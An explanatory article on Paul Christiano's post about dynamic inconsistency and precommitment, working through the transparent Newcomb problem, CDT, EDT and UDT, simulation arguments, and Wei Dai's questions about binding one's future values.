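# Paul Christiano on decision theory and dynamic inconsistency: should agents bind their future selves?

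## Dynamic inconsistency, precommitment and the transparent Newcomb problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of the theory deals with one choice at one moment. Plans are harder because people often know when they make one that they won't feel like carrying it out. If you foresee that you will later want something else, should you restrict your future choices now?

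An agent is dynamically inconsistent when its earlier and later selves rank the same options differently, so that the later self departs from the earlier self's plan. An agent precommits, or binds itself, when it takes a step now that fixes what it will do later, whatever it then prefers.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed the question in *Decision theory and dynamic inconsistency*, a July 2022 post on the blog Sideways View and on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The post centres on a puzzle about a predictor and two see-through boxes, and Christiano argues that looking into the boxes changes what the player wants. He thinks the topic could matter in some odd but possible situations, and regards it as unrelated to his work on aligning AI with human interests.

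### Time and information

The textbook case of dynamic inconsistency is impatience. People and other animals give a reward less weight the further off it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), experiments in psychology suggest that this discounting often reverses preferences, so that someone who prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are distant switches to the smaller one once it is close.

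Hyperbolic discounting is the standard model of this. In a simple version, a reward of A dollars that lies D days ahead is worth A/(1 + D) today. Suppose a person can have $50 on day 10 or $80 on day 12. On day 0, the $50 is worth 50/11, about 4.5, and the $80 is worth 80/13, about 6.2, so the person plans to wait for the $80. The preference switches on day 8, when the $50 is worth about 16.7 and the $80 is worth 16. On day 10, the $50 is worth 50 and the $80 is worth 80/3, about 27, so the person takes the $50. The passage of time alone reverses the preference, since the person has learned nothing new and the rewards are the same.

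Exponential discounting has no such effect. If every day of delay takes 10% off a reward's value, the $80 is worth about 1.3 times as much as the $50 on days 0, 8 and 10, so the agent keeps its plan to wait.

Someone who knows that they discount hyperbolically can benefit from precommitment. For example, a worker may want a decent retirement but each month prefer one more small indulgence to saving. The worker can join a scheme that takes the money out of their pay, penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. A promise to a friend may also work, if the worker hates breaking promises. Both devices make the bad choice less attractive but leave the later self free to make it, whereas strict binding removes the choice.

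New information can also create a conflict between an earlier self and a later one, though it usually doesn't. Someone who plans to carry an umbrella if the forecast is bad, and then carries one after hearing a bad forecast, does what their earlier self wanted. The two selves conflict only when the later self responds to the information in a way the earlier self would have rejected.

A shopkeeper's threat to prosecute thieves is a case of that kind. Suppose a theft costs the shop $200, and prosecuting costs another $500 and recovers nothing. It is the shop's last year, so there is no later reputation to protect. If thieves expect the owner to prosecute, the chance of a theft is 5%; if they expect leniency, it is 90%. Before anything happens, the policy of prosecuting has an expected cost of 0.05 × $700 = $35, and the policy of leniency costs 0.9 × $200 = $180, so the owner prefers to be someone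 who prosecutes. Once a theft occurs, prosecuting means paying $500 for nothing, and the owner would rather let it go. The owner's preference changed because they learned which of the possible cases was the real one, not because time passed.

Even a fully Bayesian shop owner ends up at odds with their earlier self, because the chance of a theft depends on what other people expect the owner to do after one. A Bayesian agent, roughly, maximises expected utility and revises its probabilities by the standard rule when it learns something. A well-known result by the economist Peter Hammond might seem to rule such cases out, but it applies to problems in which the agent faces nature rather than other people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Hammond showed that only a fully Bayesian agent can plan to follow whichever path through a series of choices looks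 best at the start.

Writers on sequential choice distinguish a few ways of handling a foreseeable change of mind. A naive chooser starts the plan that looks best now and assumes that their later self will follow it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what their later self will want and picks the best plan that self will actually carry out. A resolute chooser keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, even at the point where they would otherwise depart from it.

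Ulysses and the sirens are the standard example. He would most like to hear the sirens' song unbound and then sail home. Coming home after the humiliation of being tied to the mast is second best, and staying on the island forever is worst. A naive Ulysses sails unbound, intending to go home, and never does. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees that the song will change his desires and orders the crew to tie him up.

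Resoluteness is the contested option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the problem that choosing against one's preferences to honour an old plan seems to defy the very notion of a preference. If the agent cares about keeping commitments, their preferences when they choose should already reflect that. Even defenders of resolute choice do not generally apply it to someone whose desires have changed as much as Ulysses's.

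### The game and its payoffs

Christiano's puzzle has the same structure as the shopkeeper's problem, with a predictor in place of the thieves. It derives from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. In the original, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it, the player may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box holding $1,000. The opaque box holds either a fortune or nothing, depending on what a predictor expected the player to do.

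In Christiano's version of the transparent Newcomb problem, the player can see into both boxes before choosing. The small box holds $1,000, and the big box holds either $10,000 or nothing. The player may take the contents of one box or both. A very accurate predictor has put $10,000 in the big box if and only if they predict that the player would not take the small box, regardless of what the player sees in the big one.

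The word "regardless" makes this a demanding test. To earn the $10,000, a player has to be someone who would leave the $1,000 even after seeing that the big box is empty. In another common version, the predictor asks only what the player would do on seeing a full box, so a player could pass and still take the $1,000 whenever the big box was empty.

A policy assigns an action to each possible observation. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four policies, leaving aside players who toss a coin. Let p be the chance that the predictor predicts a player correctly, and assume it is the same for all players.

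| What the player would do | Perfect predictor | Expected sum at accuracy p | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box in both cases | $10,000 | 10,000p | $9,000 |
| Take the small box in both cases | $1,000 | 1,000 + 10,000(1 − p) | $2,000 |
| Leave it beside a full box, take it beside an empty one | $1,000 | 1,000p + 10,000(1 − p) | $1,900 |
| Take it beside a full box, leave it beside an empty one | $0 | 11,000(1 − p) | $1,100 |

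A player who always leaves the small box gets $10,000 when the predictor is right and nothing when the predictor is wrong, for an expected value of 10,000p. A player who always takes it gets a certain $1,000, plus another $10,000 if the predictor wrongly filled the big box. The two policies have equal expected value when 10,000p = 11,000 − 10,000p, that is, at p = 0.55. Above that figure, always leaving the small box is the best of the four policies, so the puzzle only needs a predictor a little more accurate than a coin toss.

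One reader of Christiano's post objected that no predictor could be very accurate, even if it could simulate the player's brain perfectly. A contrarian who wants only to spite the predictor could take both boxes when the big one is full and leave the small one when the big one is empty, which seems to make the predictor wrong either way. Another commenter pointed out that this closely resembles the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. That proof also constructs something that does the opposite of what was predicted.

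The objection would succeed if the predictor had to fill the big box exactly when the player actually leaves the small one, because a contrarian would make that rule impossible to follow. But under Christiano's rule, the predictor fills the big box only if the player would leave the small one whether the big box was full or empty. A contrarian would take the small box if the big one were full, so the predictor correctly leaves the big box empty. The contrarian then spitefully leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the forecast also covered what the contrarian would have done if the big box had been full, which a single round can't show.

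### What each theory has the player do

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act whose expected outcome is best when the act itself is treated as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists want an agent to choose an act because it brings about something good, and object to choosing one because it is good news.

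CDT and EDT lead to different choices when the big box is opaque. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because the money is already in the big box or not, and the small box adds $1,000 either way. A follower of EDT leaves the small box, because doing so is strong evidence that the big box is full. With Christiano's amounts and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, they calculate an expected payoff of $9,000 if they leave the small box and $2,000 if they take it.

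When the big box is transparent, followers of CDT and EDT both take the small box too. The CDT follower reasons as before. The EDT follower can now see what the big box holds, so their choice gives no further evidence about its contents. If the big box is empty, they get $0 by leaving the small box and $1,000 by taking it. If it is full, they get $10,000 by leaving the small box and $11,000 by taking it. Since the predictor knows they will take the small box in either case, the big box is nearly always empty.

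Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai first proposed on LessWrong, is the rule of following the policy that looked best before any observation, even after observing. The difference is easy to see in symbols. Write U for how well things turn out, o for what the agent has observed, a for an act and π for a policy. Then:

- a follower of EDT picks the act a with the highest E[U | o, a], the expected value of U given the observation and the act;
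- a follower of CDT picks the act with the highest E[U | o, do(a)], where "do" means that the act counts only through what it causes;
- a follower of UDT picks the policy with the highest E[U | π], and then does whatever π prescribes for o.

Under the first two rules the agent updates, which means they revise their probabilities on an observation and then choose by the revised probabilities alone. Under the third, the agent uses the observation only to find which line of the policy to carry out. Given the values of E[U | π] in the table, when p is above 0.55 a follower of UDT leaves the small box whatever they see. This costs them $1,000 they could have picked up if the other box is full. Leaving the small box is harder to accept when the other box is empty, because they go home with nothing. That happens to them only when the predictor has made a mistake, which at p = 0.9 is one time in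 ten.

Followers of CDT and EDT would also like to be people who leave the small box, if asked early enough. In his blog post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats it as uncontroversial that anyone who can commit, before the predictor makes the forecast, to leaving the smaller sum should do so. He means commitment in a strong sense, in which the later self becomes an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides anything. The same reasoning applies to the transparent game. At p = 0.9 the commitment raises a player's expected winnings from $2,000 to $9,000, so a follower of either theory should be willing to pay up to $7,000 for it.

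Followers of CDT and EDT stop wanting to bind themselves at different times, though. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, binding cannot affect what is inside, so a follower of CDT declines to bind themselves even before looking. A follower of EDT still chooses to bind themselves at that point, provided the predictor is also accurate about people who do so this late, because that choice is evidence that the big box is full. They stop wanting to only when they look, so their later self disagrees with their earlier one purely because of new information.

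Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, suggests that a firm resolution is no substitute for a binding device. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money in the morning and need not drink the toxin to keep it. Side bets and hypnotists are against the rules. Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but they can see that by the afternoon they will have no reason to, and it is hard to intend what you are confident you won't do. A player who resolves to leave the small box, but who will follow CDT or EDT when the time comes, is in the same position. The predictor goes by what the player would do, so a resolution the player won't keep doesn't help.

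Some people leave the small box for reasons that have little to do with EDT. Schwarz found that many of the undergraduates in one class who favoured leaving the $1,000 in the original problem agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent. They argued that committing to leave the $1,000 would make the larger prize likely. This is one teacher's impression of one class, but it suggests that people who favour leaving the $1,000 are often endorsing a commitment to leave it. That leaves open what someone should do if they never had the chance to commit.

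Philosophers disagree about whether such a person's losses count against the rule they follow. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described cases in which agents who cannot bind themselves follow standard decision theory into a disastrous series of choices. They defended the theory, arguing that a rule is not at fault if it leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. On this view, a player who goes home with $1,000 has reasoned well and only lacked a way to commit in advance. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and rejects it. If Meacham is right, defenders of CDT or EDT need another explanation of why the player's failure to get the $10,000 does not count against their theory.

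## Christiano's view: seeing the box changes what the agent wants

EDT and UDT agents both leave the small box when the big one is opaque, but when it is transparent, EDT agents take the small box and UDT agents still leave it. Christiano thinks they differ mostly because they want different things, whereas the usual explanation is that they accept different rules for choosing. On his account, a player who sees inside the big box takes the $1,000 because they have stopped caring about some of the people they cared about a moment earlier. He described this as one of the main ways his view of decision theory had changed over the previous few years.

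### A creature with new goals every day

Christiano starts with a creature that pursues its goals rationally on any given day but gets completely new goals each midnight. On Monday it wants to create art and beauty, and on Tuesday joy and happiness. Monday's creature would like to stop the change, since after midnight nobody will be working on the art. But Tuesday's creature isn't irrational when it drops the art, because it has no special reason to go back to Monday's projects. Christiano considers it a matter of semantics whether this is one agent or a series of them.

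The creatures could still gain from cooperating, but they can't bargain in the normal way because Tuesday's creature can no longer affect Monday. Christiano suggests two substitutes for bargaining. If Tuesday's creature thinks its choices are correlated with those of Monday's creature, it may do best by being kind to Wednesday's. And if Monday's creature was good at predicting Tuesday's, Tuesday's creature may do best by repaying Monday's creature for any preparations it made for Tuesday's.

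A commenter pointed out that neither reason would persuade a follower of EDT who already knew how helpful Monday's creature had been, since their own actions would give them no further evidence about it. Christiano agreed that this kind of cooperation works only for followers of UDT, or for agents who suspect that they exist in someone else's imagination. The same reasons would apply between two unrelated creatures that could predict each other equally well, so sharing a body doesn't strengthen them.

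### The bell and the two cities

Human goals don't change at midnight, so Christiano uses himself as a more familiar example. At 7AM he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8AM. He doesn't care which Paul stubs his toe, the one who hears the bell or the one who hears silence. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much prefer that the other Paul stub his toe.

Suppose someone offers Paul a deal at 7AM. If the bell rings, he will stub his toe once. If it doesn't, he will avoid two stubbed toes he would otherwise have had. In expectation, the deal adds half a stubbed toe and prevents a whole one, so he accepts. If the bell then rings, he wants to back out.

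One could reply that Paul always cared about what happens to him and only learned at 8AM what was real. Christiano therefore changes the example so that both Pauls are real. Someone duplicates Paul at 7AM and sends the copies to two cities, and the bell rings in only one of them. His preferences still shift as before. Until he learns which city he is in, he is indifferent between the two Pauls, and once he hears the bell he favours the one who heard it.

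To the objection that Paul may only have been uncertain about which copy he was, Christiano replies by pointing to the moment before the duplication. At that moment, Paul knows exactly what is about to happen and knows that he cares about both copies. Some time between then and the bell, he comes to care more narrowly about his own copy.

Someone could still insist that Paul only ever cared about himself, and didn't know which copy he would become. Christiano finds this very unpersuasive, because he sees no reason to think there is a fact about which copy is "him". But he thinks the dispute is semantic by this point. We can say either that Paul's preferences change, or that they stay fixed but refer to "the real me", a phrase whose meaning changes. Preferences of the second sort are indexical, meaning that they refer to "me", "here" or "now", so what they favour changes as one learns who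 and where one is.

He seems right that the choice of description doesn't remove the inconsistency. The test is whether the earlier self would approve of how the later self responds to the news. Someone who picks up an umbrella after a bad forecast passes. Paul fails because, before the duplication, he would want each copy to accept one stubbed toe to save the other from two, but each copy would refuse once it knew which city it was in.

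Christiano doesn't think rationality requires anyone to be like this. A different mind might care about all creatures equally, or about every nearby copy of itself. He thinks many humans are roughly like him in that they care somewhat about others and have a distinctive concern for what they themselves will experience.

### From the bell to the boxes

Before looking, a player of the transparent game cares about all the possible versions of themselves, weighted by probability. When they see an empty big box, they stop caring about the versions who saw a full one. They can now only leave with $1,000 or with nothing, so a player who would spend the money on themselves has good reason to take the small box. Their self of a minute ago would see this as a tragedy. Christiano thinks the creature's situation at midnight has the same structure.

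Unlike the creature's preferences, which change with time, the player's change with information, so the player can prevent the change by closing their eyes. A follower of EDT who doesn't look leaves the small box, as they would if the big box were opaque. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a blindfold is therefore worth up to $7,000 to them, as much as a binding commitment. (This assumes the predictor forecasts what the blindfolded player will do. If the predictor instead forecast what the player would do after looking, the blindfold would be useless.) A follower of CDT gains nothing from a blindfold, because they take both boxes whether they look or not.

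Paying to avoid free information is odd. Normally you can't expect to lose by learning something, since you can always act as if you hadn't. A follower of EDT won't do that, because after looking they no longer want to. On Christiano's view, the blindfold is therefore a sensible step for someone who expects to want something else soon, like Ulysses having himself tied up. Without that explanation, it looks like a good example of what the philosopher David Lewis complained about in 1981, that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news.

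One commenter found a gap in the analogy. Suppose the player would leave the small box on seeing a full big one. Then the full-box version of the player gets $10,000 whatever the empty-box version would do. The chance that the big box is full is 90% if the empty-box version would also leave the small box, and 10% if it would take it. So by refusing the $1,000, the empty-box version makes full-box versions more likely to exist but doesn't make any of them better off.

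The commenter called this a nitpick, but it shows that the two cases differ. When one Paul stubs his toe to save the other from two stubbed toes, someone is better off. The player at the start of the box game needs a further preference about which versions of themselves come to exist, and they lose this preference when they look. Christiano says that the versions might have preferences about their own existence, and that this wouldn't change his basic conclusion. He seems right about the inconsistency, since the player's ranking of policies still reverses. It is less clear that the versions are "in conflict", as he puts it, because a full-box version has no complaint against an empty-box version who takes the money.

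### Altruists and worlds that did not happen

Christiano treats people who want money to improve the world as a separate case, because anyone can put a dollar to good use, whereas a stubbed toe hurts a particular person.

In the case of the two cities, such a person's preferences never change. Christiano says that he would pay $1 to give his counterpart $2 both before and after hearing the bell, because the counterpart can spend the money just as well and Christiano doesn't care who does the good.

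The single-city case is harder. Suppose giving up $1 when the bell rings means there would have been $2 more for good causes if it hadn't rung. Once the bell has rung, an altruist who cares only about creatures in the actual world keeps the dollar, while one who still cares about creatures in the world where it didn't ring gives it up. Christiano thinks a rational mind could be of either kind, and that the difference is again in what the mind wants.

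He adds that many people's intuitions depend on why the bell rang. If it rang by objective chance, there may be distant worlds, or other branches of this one, where copies of you faced the same situation and heard nothing. If it rang by logical necessity (for example, because some far-off digit of π is odd), silence was never possible, and you just didn't know it. It is harder to care about people in a world that couldn't have existed. Christiano thinks most humans feel at least some pull towards caring only about people in this world.

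### If the player might be a simulation

Christiano says the conflict is starkest if the predictor runs detailed simulations to decide whether to fill the big box. There are then three copies of the player. Two are in the predictor's mind, one seeing an empty box and the other a full one. The third is outside, in front of the real boxes. A player who sees an empty box can't tell whether they are inside or outside.

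A selfish player who understood all this would still take the small box. If they are simulated, the only person they can help by refusing is a different human outside, whom they don't care about. Christiano gives them a 50% chance of being outside, where taking the small box gets them $1,000. So taking it is worth $500 to them in expectation, and refusing is worth nothing.

A commenter objected that the player's chance of being outside the simulation depends on the player's own policy. If the predictor is perfect and the player would leave the small box whatever they saw, the real big box is full, so anyone who sees an empty one must be in a simulation. The commenter concluded that even a selfish player who sees an empty big box might as well leave the small one, because a player who would leave it is in a simulation and has no real money to lose.

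The objection is right about the probability, but it only makes the selfish player indifferent between taking the small box and leaving it, and an imperfect predictor removes that indifference. Suppose the predictor always runs both simulations and then gets the real box's contents wrong one time in ten. Suppose also that the player's chance of being real is the expected number of real players who see an empty box, divided by the expected number of all copies, real or simulated, who see one. For a player who always leaves the small box, that chance is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. For one who always takes it, the chance is 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. In both cases, the player expects to gain something by taking the $1,000.

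Perfect predictors also cause a technical problem for EDT. No real player ever sees a full box and takes the small one too, so a follower of EDT who sees a full box and is sure that they are real has to evaluate an act with probability zero. The same problem had come up earlier in a comment on Christiano's *EDT vs CDT* (2018), which gave a basic argument for EDT. The comment, quoted in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, described an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent lives in a deterministic universe, knows its own source code and is certain that it will take the $5. Asking what would follow from taking the $10 then gives a meaningless answer, which could lead the agent to take the $5 and so make its belief true. A sequel, *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), took up this problem as an argument for CDT. In the box game, a player who thinks they may be simulated avoids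 the problem, because a simulated player can see a full box and take the small one as well.

Unlike selfish players, altruists have a reason to refuse the $1,000, because they might be in a simulation where refusing benefits the player outside. Suppose the player leaves the small box when the big one is full and takes it when the big one is empty. Refusing then gets the outside player $10,000 instead of $1,000 if the altruist is simulated, but loses $1,000 if the altruist is real. When the two cases are equally likely, refusing is worth 0.5 × $9,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $4,000 on average. It is worthwhile whenever the chance of being simulated is above 10%.

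The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), had already used simulation to defend leaving the small box in the original, opaque game. He argued that anything able to predict your behaviour as well as you can is another copy of you. You could base your choice on any childhood memory, so a reliable predictor would have to simulate all of them. You therefore can't know that you aren't the simulation, and your choice may cause the big box to be full without influencing the past. One reader doubted that the predictor would need to emulate more than a small part of the brain. Another replied that people have limited computing power, so they can't base a choice on just any aspect of their experience.

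In a reply to a reader, Aaronson assumes that a simulated player still wants to maximise the earnings of the player in the real world. This assumption matters for Christiano's view because it holds for an altruist but not for his selfish player, who could accept the rest of Aaronson's argument and still take the $1,000.

Even the altruist has to guess why someone is simulating them. One commenter imagined a predictor who fills the big box if and only if the player would take the $1,000 in the transparent game. If the simulation serves that predictor, an altruist helps the person outside by taking the $1,000. If this purpose and the ordinary one were equally likely and had equal stakes, they would cancel out, and the altruist would take the $1,000 because they might be real. There is some reason to think the ordinary purpose is more likely, since a predictor who plays the game as described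 and works by simulation has to run these simulations, while someone would have had to invent the reversed game. But decision theory doesn't settle which purpose is more likely, because that depends on who runs simulations and why.

### How far CDT, EDT and UDT agree

Christiano extends the idea beyond literal simulations. In many problems, what you would do on seeing X affects what happens when X is false. You could always suppose that a version of you exists in the hypothetical where X is false, and sees X anyway. Then seeing X never shows you that X is true, so you can never update on it.

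For someone who accepts this and has no indexical preferences, CDT, EDT and UDT agree. An altruist who sees an empty big box leaves the small one under all three theories. Under CDT, they leave it because doing so may cause the real big box to be full. Under EDT, they leave it because their choice is evidence about whether the real big box, which they may not have seen, is full. Under UDT, they leave it because that was the best policy at the start.

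Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how generally CDT agrees with the best prior policy. In their opening example, the opaque box may hold $1,000,000 and the other holds $1,000. If a CDT agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the predictor's simulation, it values leaving the $1,000 box $499,500 more than taking it (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000).

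The player's choice can depend on how they calculate the probability that they are being simulated. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, simulates the player on tails and fills the big box at random on heads, and so is right only 75% of the time. There is one copy of the player on heads and there are two on tails. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it between the two copies, so they think they have a 1/4 chance of being simulated. "Thirders" use the expected number of copies, which gives 1/3. If the small box holds $1,000, both leave it. If it holds $400,000, leaving it is still the better policy beforehand, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $650,000. A thirder who follows CDT compares a third of $1,000,000 with two thirds of $400,000 and leaves it, but a halfer who follows CDT compares $250,000 with $300,000 and takes it.

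The thirder's success is an instance of a general result. In 1997 Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that when a problem involves only exact copies of the agent, a follower of CDT with thirder beliefs could always accept the best prior policy. Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors and twins who resemble the agent less exactly, as long as their behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy.

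A policy passes the "could accept" test if an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain from departing from it, but bad policies can also pass. In one of their examples, two twins each choose whether to testify against the other, and one of them chooses twice without remembering the first choice. Three policies pass for the twin who chooses once: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best available, and the 36% policy is the worst.

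Something similar happens with transparent boxes. For problems with several possible observations, Cooper and colleagues test the agent's response to each one while holding the rest of the policy fixed. In Christiano's game, always leaving the small box passes this test, but so does always taking it. A player who would take the small box when the big one is full has already lost the $10,000, so leaving it when the big one is empty would only cost them another $1,000. CDT with the right beliefs allows the altruist to follow the best policy but doesn't guarantee that they will.

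Cooper and colleagues also prove that in some problems where the environment can react abruptly to tiny changes in the agent's policy, no follower of CDT whose beliefs meet two mild conditions will accept the best prior policy. The first condition is that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and sees its own act as making that copy's matching act more likely. The second is that it gives no probability to situations that can't arise. The positive results also don't apply to a selfish player, because the agent in this model values the final outcome the same way whether it is the real agent or a simulation.

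### What Christiano concludes

Christiano says he partly accepts the sceptical view that he might always be inside a hypothetical, but he also thinks explicitly about how much he cares about worlds that he "knows" don't exist. He justifies caring about them largely by radical uncertainty, since we may be the ones who don't exist, and someone in a real world may be thinking about us.

Christiano ends up tentatively comfortable using UDT, and no longer finds updating very plausible as a fundamental principle of choice. But he doesn't think reflective stability is much of an argument for leaving the small box in the transparent game. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to change its own values or decision procedure. A selfish player who takes the small box is not stable, because before looking they would have changed themselves if they could. Monday's creature is not stable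 either, but that gives Tuesday's creature no reason to make art. Christiano considers his own altruistic preferences roughly stable and his indexical ones unstable, so how closely his behavior matches UDT depends on which preferences are at stake.

In a 2019 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano had already called the disagreement about whether to be updateless largely semantic, separating it from the question of whether to reason causally or evidentially. He suggested that philosophers who follow CDT ask which act is right, while people who design AI systems ask what kind of decision-maker to build. He thought that most followers of CDT would agree that they should stop being people who do the "right" thing, if they could. By 2022 he attributed much of the disagreement to differences in what people care about.

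Christiano also raised the simulation idea in the interview, when discussing Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once they reach town. Christiano said that, standing at the cash machine, he would be open to the idea that he was inside the head of someone reasoning about him. He also suggested a rough rule for everyday life, that when you make a decision, you should count the consequences of other people having believed you would make it. For example, someone tempted to reveal a secret should consider that nobody would have told it to them if they were known to reveal secrets.

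## When to bind a later self: the exchange with Wei Dai and other commenters

In a July 2022 comment, Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, asked Christiano whether someone who can foresee that their preferences will narrow, as Paul's do when he hears the bell, should prevent it. Dai had raised a version of this question eleven years earlier.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) assumes that if people are selfish, evolution made them so, and asks how one would program selfishness into an AI. It describes three designs:

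- The agent values its own perceptions. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical AI that maximises the reward it expects to receive through its inputs.
- The agent has fixed preferences about the world, which include a detailed description of itself that its designer wrote in at the start.
- The agent's preferences about the world change as it observes things. It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

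The design with changing preferences is close to how Christiano later described himself. When Paul hears the bell, he stops caring specially about the Paul who heard silence.

Dai thought that only the agent with a built-in description would be reflectively stable, because the other two refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. In a typical version, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, an agent that values its perceptions expects only to lose $100 by paying, and an agent with narrowing concern no longer cares about the self who saw heads. Before the toss, both would have rewritten themselves to pay on tails if they could.

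Commenters argued about whether AIXI refuses to pay. AIXI is an uncomputable procedure that considers only computable worlds, so no world it considers can contain AIXI itself. The result is clearer for a simplified agent that considers two worlds, one for each side of the coin. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the heads world a probability of zero and keeps its $100.

The stable design doesn't seem to fit humans, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. Dai suggested that people may have one of the unstable designs, or may once have had one and changed themselves into the stable kind.

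One commenter replied that a brain needs only a pointer to its owner. An address in a computer's memory picks out the right data without describing it, as long as the address stays on that computer. This explains how a newborn could be selfish, but it doesn't seem to make selfishness stable. If someone duplicates Paul, both copies have the same pointer, but it picks out a different man in each city.

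### Freezing, rewinding or keeping selfish values

According to Dai's post, an AI with narrowing concern would replace its changing preferences with a fixed copy of its current ones. Humans have more options because they judge themselves by something that Dai finds mysterious and calls "normativity" or "philosophy". A person might decide that the earlier changes to their values were mistakes and reverse them. Or they might keep their "irrational" way of deciding, perhaps because they value having one that isn't too alien.

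Suppose Paul gets the technology to do this at 8:01, just after hearing the bell in one of the two cities. If he freezes his values, he will keep favouring himself over the Paul in the silent city, but if someone duplicates him again at noon, he will care about both new copies permanently. If he rewinds his values by a few minutes, he will care about the Paul in the silent city again. If he rewinds them to before his first observation, he will no longer be selfish at all. Dai did not say which option Paul should choose, and concluded only that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

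Dai also considered rewinding values to before birth, in two posts about the economist Robin Hanson's idea of pre-rationality. As *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains, the idea is that an agent should treat the details of how it was created like an update to its beliefs. Dai asked whether the same should apply to values. If so, every version of you that could have been born, with whatever genes, would have to share one set of values. Dai thought this looked like a reductio ad absurdum of pre-rationality, unless there was some reason to apply it only to beliefs. One person replied that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only you change, but values are about you. If that is right, a change in Paul's values isn't enough to show that he should change them back.

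### Dai's challenge and Christiano's reply

In 2022, Dai asked whether Christiano would, and should, alter his brain before the duplication, if he could, so that both copies would keep caring about each other after the bell.

Dai also questioned Christiano's claim that an agent free to modify itself at some time T would benefit from implementing an efficient compromise among all the copies that fork off after T. What those copies want depends on what the agent does at T. If the agent stops its preferences from changing, all the copies will want the same thing, so "implement a compromise" just means "stop your preferences from changing". Christiano might instead have meant a compromise among the copies that would have existed if the agent had left itself alone. Dai asked what would justify using those copies' preferences, given that the agent's choice means nobody will have them.

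Christiano replied that, if possible, you would want to resolve to keep caring about all the copies even after learning which one you are. He didn't think you would particularly want to undo changes that had already happened. This fits his view that Monday's creature has a reason to prevent the midnight change but Tuesday's has no reason to reverse it.

Christiano thought that a Paul who missed the chance to bind himself could still treat his copies well, because ordinary decision-theoretic and moral arguments have a lot of force between copies. He thought these arguments were enough to recover a high degree of altruism and approximate Pareto efficiency, where Pareto efficiency means that no copy could do better without another doing worse.

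Christiano was less sure about preference change in general. He thought it unclear whether you should modify yourself to prevent it unless doing so is "super cheap", because you have complicated decision-theoretic relationships with your past and future copies. The midnight creature example suggests one such complication. Tuesday's creature wants joy only because Monday's didn't freeze its love of art. If Tuesday's creature considers what rule all the creatures should follow, always freezing looks bad to it, because under that rule it would still be making art.

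He thought the case for paying was much clearer when your preferences are about to randomly become either A or B. It would then be worth paying to have them become a suitably weighted mixture of the two instead.

For example, suppose a coin toss will decide whether someone ends up caring only about art or only about happiness. After heads, they will care about art but be able to produce either one unit of art or three of happiness. After tails, they will care about happiness but be able to produce either one unit of happiness or three of art. If they do nothing, they will produce one unit of whatever they come to care about, for an expected output of half a unit of each. If they arrange before the toss to care about both equally, they will produce three units of happiness after heads and three of art after tails, raising the expected output of each to 1.5 units.

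The agent has to modify itself before it sees the coin, or it misses the opportunity. Before the toss there is only one agent and nobody to bargain with. After heads, an unmodified art lover would see no reason to make happiness, since the extra art would have come only after tails.

The mixture argument also helps with Dai's question about whose preferences to use. Before the duplication, Paul knows that one copy will come to favour the Paul who hears the bell and the other will come to favour the Paul who hears silence. An equal mixture of those preferences is indifferent between the two Pauls, as he already is. So he ends up with the same preferences whether he compromises between the parochial preferences his copies would otherwise develop or stops his preferences from changing. Christiano concluded that the argument for preventing this kind of change is unusually strong.

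The argument is much weaker for Monday's creature. If it is certain to want joy on Tuesday, it has only one possible successor, so there is no trade to arrange. If a coin toss will decide whether Tuesday's creature wants joy or knowledge, the mixture includes joy and knowledge but no art. Someone would also have to decide how much knowledge a given amount of joy is worth. Weighting is easier for Paul because his copies are so alike.

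### What binding adds

In another comment, Christiano said the transparent Newcomb problem is an unusually clear case where you should want to keep your values from changing. He argued that your current values are a reasonable compromise among your possible future selves, so keeping them is a way to carry out important win-win trades.

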